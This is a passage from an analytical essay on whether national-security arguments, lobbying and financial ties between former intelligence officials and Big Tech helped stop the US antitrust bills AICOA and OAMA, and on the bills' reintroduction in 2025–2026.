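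The evidence is much weaker than the word "catastrophic" suggests. CCIA cited, among other sources, a report on the finance sector by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The report covers January 2023 to June 2024, so 14 of its 18 months came before the platforms had to comply.

Even a clear rise in malware after March 2024 would not prove the industry's claim, since malware may have risen everywhere. A proper test would compare iPhones in the EU with iPhones in countries where Apple kept its monopoly, or trace infections to the store that supplied the app. Independent evidence of this kind is still scarce, so the industry's claim remains unproven. This does not prove Schneier right either, because if few Europeans use the new stores, even a badly run one would barely affect the statistics.

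The change in Europe was also milder than the one Apple feared. Apple announced in January 2024 that it would still run a basic check, called notarization, on every iPhone app in the EU, whichever store offered it. The European experience therefore provides some evidence about Schneier's narrower proposal, in which other stores compete while someone still checks the apps, but little about letting people install unchecked software.

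### Who was paying whom?

Soon after the September 2021 letter appeared, Politico found that all twelve signatories had ties to major technology companies. Some had worked with the companies directly, and others had served organizations the companies funded. Greenwald quotes the analysis at length. Seven of the twelve, including Panetta and Morell, had roles at Beacon Global Strategies, a public relations firm whose clients included Google, according to a person familiar with the matter. Townsend advised American Edge, a Facebook-funded group that opposed stronger antitrust laws. Coats was a senior adviser at King & Spalding, a law firm that had represented Google before the House antitrust subcommittee, as The Western Journal's *Internet Watchdog Says Ex-Intelligence Community Officials Are Echoing Big Tech Talking Points* reported.

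Politico also counted as industry ties Townsend's seats on the boards of the Atlantic Council and other policy institutes, which received money from technology companies. Such a seat is a much weaker connection to those companies than a consulting fee.

Jeh Johnson, a partner at the law firm Paul, Weiss, was among the signatories of the April 2022 letter, along with Panetta, Morell and Townsend. Paul, Weiss (2022) announced the letter on its website and said that Johnson had helped to draft it. Clapper was a consultant to CCIA by May 2022.

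The most serious case is O'Brien's. In April 2022 he told the Washington Examiner that he had no Big Tech companies among his clients, and in June he signed the letter to Republican leaders. Fang (2024), in *Intelligence Officials Secretly Paid by Big Tech to Fight Antitrust Reforms*, reported from tax disclosures that CCIA had paid O'Brien's consulting firm at least $1,012,500. The signatories had not mentioned the payments, so members of Congress who read the June letter had no way to know that the companies' lobby was paying one of its leading authors. CCIA also repeatedly cited O'Brien as though he were a neutral expert. His April statement may have been literally true, because CCIA is a trade association and the work may have begun later.

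CCIA used an old video of former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice to make her look like an opponent of the bills, according to The Daily Beast. The news site Protocol found that Rice had not been talking about antitrust reform, and her representatives asked CCIA to take the video down.

The supporters had interests too. Ridge was a security adviser to the Coalition for App Fairness, whose members, including Epic Games and Spotify, stood to save a great deal in fees if OAMA passed. The note under his Inquirer article disclosed the role but not whether it was paid. The Washington Examiner had identified him only by his former offices. Ellis was general counsel of Rumble, a video site that competes with YouTube and was then suing Google for antitrust violations. AICOA would have banned the kind of favoritism toward YouTube that Rumble alleged. The Heritage Foundation disclosed his job and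 the lawsuit at the end of the paper.

These financial ties don't make anyone's argument wrong. Ridge's point about payment processors depends on how iPhone payments work, and Clapper's complaint about the word "significant" depends on the text of the bill. The money may not have changed anyone's mind either, since companies tend to hire people who already agree with them.

The ties matter more when readers have to take a judgment on trust. The April 2022 letter relied heavily on the authority of its signatories' former offices, so a senator deciding how far to trust them had good reason to ask who else they worked for. Agreement among twelve former officials is also weaker evidence than twelve independent opinions would be, because seven of those who signed in 2021 had roles at the same firm.

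## Did the security argument stop the bills in Congress?

The security argument probably did not stop the bills on its own. Both bills died because Schumer never scheduled a vote on them, and he said the reason was a lack of votes, not national security. The security warnings did change AICOA's text and give hesitant senators a reason to ask for more time. But other pressures also worked against the bills, and some of them probably mattered more.

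### From committee approval to the year-end spending law

The Biden administration endorsed AICOA in March 2022, in Justice Department letters to both Judiciary committees. The letters used the former officials' concern about foreign rivals to argue for the bill. Peter Hyun, who signed them, wrote that America's "future global competitiveness" depended on newcomers having access to markets "free from dominant incumbents", Competition Policy International reported.

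Schumer said he supported the bills too, but The Intercept (2022) reported on April 19 that he had told the bills' advocates there would be no vote until 60 senators had committed to supporting them. This suited the opponents, because senators could decline to commit in private without having to defend a no vote on the floor.

In May Schumer nevertheless promised a vote by early summer, according to Common Dreams (2022). The Hill's *Bipartisan antitrust bill sponsors push for floor vote this month* reported that Klobuchar, Grassley and their House counterparts, David Cicilline and the Republican Ken Buck, then held a joint press conference to ask for votes in June. No votes took place that month. On July 26 Schumer told donors that AICOA was a "high priority" but did not have 60 votes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Senate’s Antitrust Crackdown Sputters as Schumer Signals Doubts* (2022). Soon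 afterwards Klobuchar conceded that the bill would have to wait until the fall because the Senate was busy with the Inflation Reduction Act, the Democrats' climate and drug-price bill.

The House could have gone first, but Pelosi was waiting for the Senate. She did not want to put her members, especially the Californians, through a difficult vote for nothing, according to TIME's *An Antitrust Bill Targeting Big Tech Appears to Have the Votes*. In September a senior Democratic aide told TIME there was "no chance" of a Senate vote before the midterm campaign. In a November 16 letter published by the free-expression group Article 19 (2022), the bills' supporters appealed to the leaders of both parties and noted that neither bill had reached the floor of either chamber.

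The last chance for AICOA and OAMA was the year-end spending bill, which Axios' *Tech legislation's 2022 scorecard* (2022) called the "final ticket" out of that Congress. The text released on the night of December 19 included neither bill, and Biden signed it ten days later. The $1.7 trillion law included the two modest antitrust bills from the House package of 2021, on merger fees and state lawsuits, according to The Hill's *Big Tech bills left out of sweeping government spending bill*. It also banned TikTok from government devices. Congress was therefore willing to act against a Chinese app and pass some antitrust law while dropping the two bills that would have changed how the largest platforms operate.

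### What the security argument changed

Opponents were using the security argument against AICOA before the April 2022 letter. CCIA's campaign against the bill, Don't Break What Works, published *The American Innovation and Choice Act Puts National Security at Risk* on January 14, 2022, six days before the Senate committee voted.

At the committee meeting, John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, called the bill "a big gift to the People's Republic of China". He said it would probably give Chinese companies the right to interoperate with American platforms. Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, worried that the bill could require American companies to share data with companies controlled by the Communist Party, though he did not think the sponsors intended this. Feinstein said the bill would stop Apple from checking that an app was safe, and that federal agencies had concerns the committee had not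 heard.

CCIA collected these remarks in *Majority of Senate Judiciary Committee Agrees* (2022), which claimed that most of the committee found serious flaws in the bill. If so, many of those members voted for it anyway. Roll Call's *Online competition measure again draws industry opposition* (2026) reports that all six votes against it came from Republicans. Feinstein had told her colleagues "I will oppose this bill today", but she must have ended up supporting it, since every Democrat voted yes.

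It would be a mistake, though, to conclude from the 16–6 vote that the security argument had failed. Some of the senators who voted yes had made it clear that they might not do so again:

- Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, said he would support the bill in committee but had "remaining concerns about privacy and security, about our global competitiveness".
- Patrick Leahy, a Vermont Democrat, wanted to be sure that the bill would not harm national security, and wanted changes before a floor vote.
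- Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, also wanted "significant changes", but his main worry was that the bill might ban useful features such as direct answers in search results.
- John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican and a cosponsor, expected to help rewrite the bill. Otherwise, he said, "I will be off this bill faster than you can say big tech."

CCIA (2022) chose these quotations to make the bill look weak, but they do show that the bill had less support on the floor than the committee vote suggested, and that security was one of several objections to it. Not every Republican who voted no did so over China. Blackburn, an original sponsor of OAMA, voted against AICOA after complaining that it had not had a proper hearing.

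The sponsors responded to security objections by rewriting the bill. The committee's exclusion of companies controlled by foreign adversaries and the cybersecurity exception in Klobuchar's May redraft are the campaign's best-documented effects. The April letter's contribution is less clear because, although the redraft came five weeks later, Coons and Leahy had been asking for changes since January. The rewriting may also have used up time the sponsors could not spare, although Schumer never gave this as his reason for waiting.

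Eric Swalwell, a California Democrat on the House Judiciary, Intelligence and Homeland Security committees, cited the April letter in *The federal government must address national security concerns in antitrust reforms*, published in CyberScoop. He wrote that Clapper, Panetta and the others had "reinforced" the case against AICOA, and he called for a pause to study it. But Swalwell had voted against the bill in 2021, so the letter supported a position he already held.

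A senator dropping the bill because of the letters would be stronger evidence that the security argument helped stop it. None of the senators whom TIME quoted in August and September 2022 mentioned the letters. However, most of them sponsored the bill and had no reason to publicize the other side's case. A doubtful senator might have found the letters persuasive without saying so.

### Did anyone carry out the review?

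The April signatories had asked the Senate Intelligence Committee, among others, to review the bills. Its chairman, the Virginia Democrat Mark Warner, was also a cosponsor of AICOA. According to unnamed sources in CyberScoop's *Sen. Warner maneuvers to secure intelligence community backing of tech antitrust bill*, he held a series of conversations with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence in mid-2022, hoping that it would "sign off" on the bill's security provisions. Another source said the intelligence agencies felt "pressured" by senators.

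The office declined to take sides, saying the agencies sometimes give technical help with draft laws but do not "weigh in on the merits of policy options". O'Brien told CyberScoop that asking the agencies to support a policy would politicize intelligence. If the sources described Warner's approach correctly, that is a fair objection, because a review that starts from the desired answer has little value. But the refusal left senators without the independent assessment that both Clapper and O'Brien had said Congress needed.

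Two weeks later, Matthew Olsen, who ran the Justice Department's national security division, told the House Judiciary Committee that he agreed with the department's March endorsement of the bill. The endorsement "reflects the input of my division," he said, according to Smalley in *DOJ national security division chief backs tech antitrust bill*. He thought several provisions already dealt with the security concerns, and offered to work on more changes if necessary.

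Olsen's support matters because he was responsible for national security at the time, unlike the former officials who signed the letters. But he was also defending his own department's position, and he published no analysis to support it. Senators who could not judge the technical questions themselves still had to decide whose authority to trust.

### Lobbying, content moderation and the election

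Edgerton and Birnbaum (2022) reported in *Big tech spent $95 million trying to kill Congress' most aggressive oversight* that Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and their trade groups had spent almost $95 million on lobbying since 2021. This figure probably includes work on other legislation, because federal lobbying reports give a total for all issues. TIME put the companies' spending on the campaign against AICOA, including television and online advertising, at more than $120 million.

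Public Citizen, a consumer group that supported AICOA, counted 603 "lobbyist engagements" against the bill and 256 for it, and found that opponents had spent six times as much as supporters.

These totals measure the companies' effort but don't show which senators they persuaded. The spending and the security argument are also not completely separate explanations, because the companies used some of the money to spread that argument. They warned in advertisements that AICOA would jeopardize cybersecurity, and CCIA recirculated Clapper's June article in *ICYMI: “Proposed Tech-Industry Legislation Would Hurt National Security”* (2022). But security was not always the industry's main message. In December, Chamber of Progress, a group with Apple, Google, Meta and Amazon among its corporate partners, ran a television advertisement claiming that OAMA would make companies "provide a soapbox to dangerous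 extremists".

That advertisement appealed to a worry that several Democrats already had. On June 14, the same day O'Brien and Ratcliffe wrote to the Republican leaders, four Democratic senators wrote to Klobuchar that they feared AICOA's ban on applying terms of service unequally would make it harder for platforms to remove hate speech and misinformation. Two of the four, Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Ron Wyden of Oregon, promised to support the bill if she changed it, according to Edgerton and Birnbaum.

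The objection about content moderation was probably harder to meet than the one about China. Senators of both parties could accept an exclusion for companies controlled by the Chinese government. But an exemption for content moderation might have gained Klobuchar Democratic votes and lost her the votes of Republicans such as Cruz, who wanted the platforms to moderate less.

The election also gave Schumer a reason to wait. Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, a Democrat in a close race, had publicly expressed concern about the bill. A congressional aide working on it told TIME that such senators feared the companies would pay for campaigns against them, and that Schumer was "taking care of his 2022-ers" first. This would explain why he put off the vote until after the November election, but not why he didn't hold one in December, when those senators no longer faced an election. The aide was guessing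 at Schumer's motives, and Schumer's office did not answer TIME's questions.

### Were there 60 votes?

Grassley said that more than 20 Republicans would vote for AICOA. If he was right, the bill could have passed without Hassan and the four senators who wrote about content moderation, because 20 Republicans and the other 45 Democrats would have made 65 votes. But if only 12 Republicans had voted for it, the total would have been 57, and the bill would have failed.

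Nobody outside the negotiations could check Grassley's figure. The bill had only 13 cosponsors in September, and a source told TIME in August that Schumer had not ordered an official count of the votes. Matt Schruers, the president of CCIA, told Bloomberg that if the supporters had enough votes, "it wouldn't be a bill, it would be a law," but even a bill with 65 supporters cannot pass if the majority leader never calls a vote.

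Kennedy gave TIME a more ordinary explanation. He said Schumer makes sponsors prove that they have the votes before he commits to "burning the floor time". This fits what Schumer said in public and in private. The Intercept reported his 60-vote condition the day after the April letter appeared and credited Politico with reporting it earlier, so the letter can hardly have been the reason for the condition.

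OAMA seems to have failed partly because it was stuck behind AICOA, the more controversial bill. OAMA had won more votes in committee and did not contain the terms-of-service ban that troubled Schatz and Wyden, but both bills were waiting for the same leader to find time for them.

The security argument could still have mattered under this explanation, because making even a few senators unwilling to commit would have made Schumer's condition harder to meet. How many senators it influenced is unknown. Four senators put their names to the content-moderation objection, but there is no comparable list for the letters from former officials.

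### The bills return

Klobuchar introduced AICOA again in 2023, but the Senate Judiciary Committee never took it up. OAMA was reintroduced in June 2025. A month earlier, Representative Kat Cammack, a Florida Republican, had introduced the similar App Store Freedom Act in the House with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The House bill would apply to app stores with more than 100 million US users, according to LegisLetter's *H.R. 3209* (2026), twice OAMA's original threshold.

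A House subcommittee held a hearing on the App Store Freedom Act and several other bills on July 22, 2026. Trahan (2026) told the subcommittee that the act "does not set prices or pick winners". The day before, small businesses and the Coalition for App Fairness (2026) had urged the committee to advance the act, citing an estimate that more competition among app stores would save consumers nearly $9 billion a year. TechNet (2026) wrote of its "strong opposition" to the act.

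Grassley and Klobuchar reintroduced AICOA on June 10, 2026. Grassley now chaired the Judiciary Committee, so the bill had a much better chance of being considered there than in 2023. The next day, ITIF's *Coalition Letter Opposing the American Innovation and Choice Online Act* asked him to reject the bill. More than 30 organizations and individuals signed the letter, including CCIA, NetChoice, the US Chamber of Commerce and the antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp.

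None of the signatories was listed as a former security official, but they warned of "a stronger competitive position for state-backed rivals abroad", much as the former officials had in 2021 and 2022. They said little about spies or cyberattacks, and their main international argument was about trade. The Trump administration had threatened trade investigations of countries that adopted rules like the DMA, and the signatories thought other governments would cite AICOA as proof that America accepted the European approach.

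This argument is more convincing than the claim that AICOA would open American platforms to hostile governments, because it doesn't depend on misreading the bill. Washington would find it awkward to punish Europe for rules similar to those Congress had just adopted. But this harm to American trade policy would have to be weighed against whatever consumers and smaller companies gained from the bill.

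The evidence about lost innovation is thinner. The signatories cited a survey, *The Hidden Cost of AI Regulations*, which reported that small European and British technology firms lost between $109,000 and $375,000 a year because of delayed AI models and products. The survey came from ACT, a trade group that also signed the letter, and its title refers to AI regulations rather than the DMA. It is therefore poor evidence of the DMA's effects and even weaker evidence of what AICOA would do.

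The signatories also argued that the government's two court victories over Google showed that existing law was enough. But the first case, over Google's search business, took almost four years to reach a ruling, and supporters of AICOA wanted clearer rules partly to avoid such delays.

In 2025 Ratcliffe, who had signed the June 2022 letter against both bills, returned to government as director of the CIA. Ellis, who had called the security argument a red herring, returned as his deputy.
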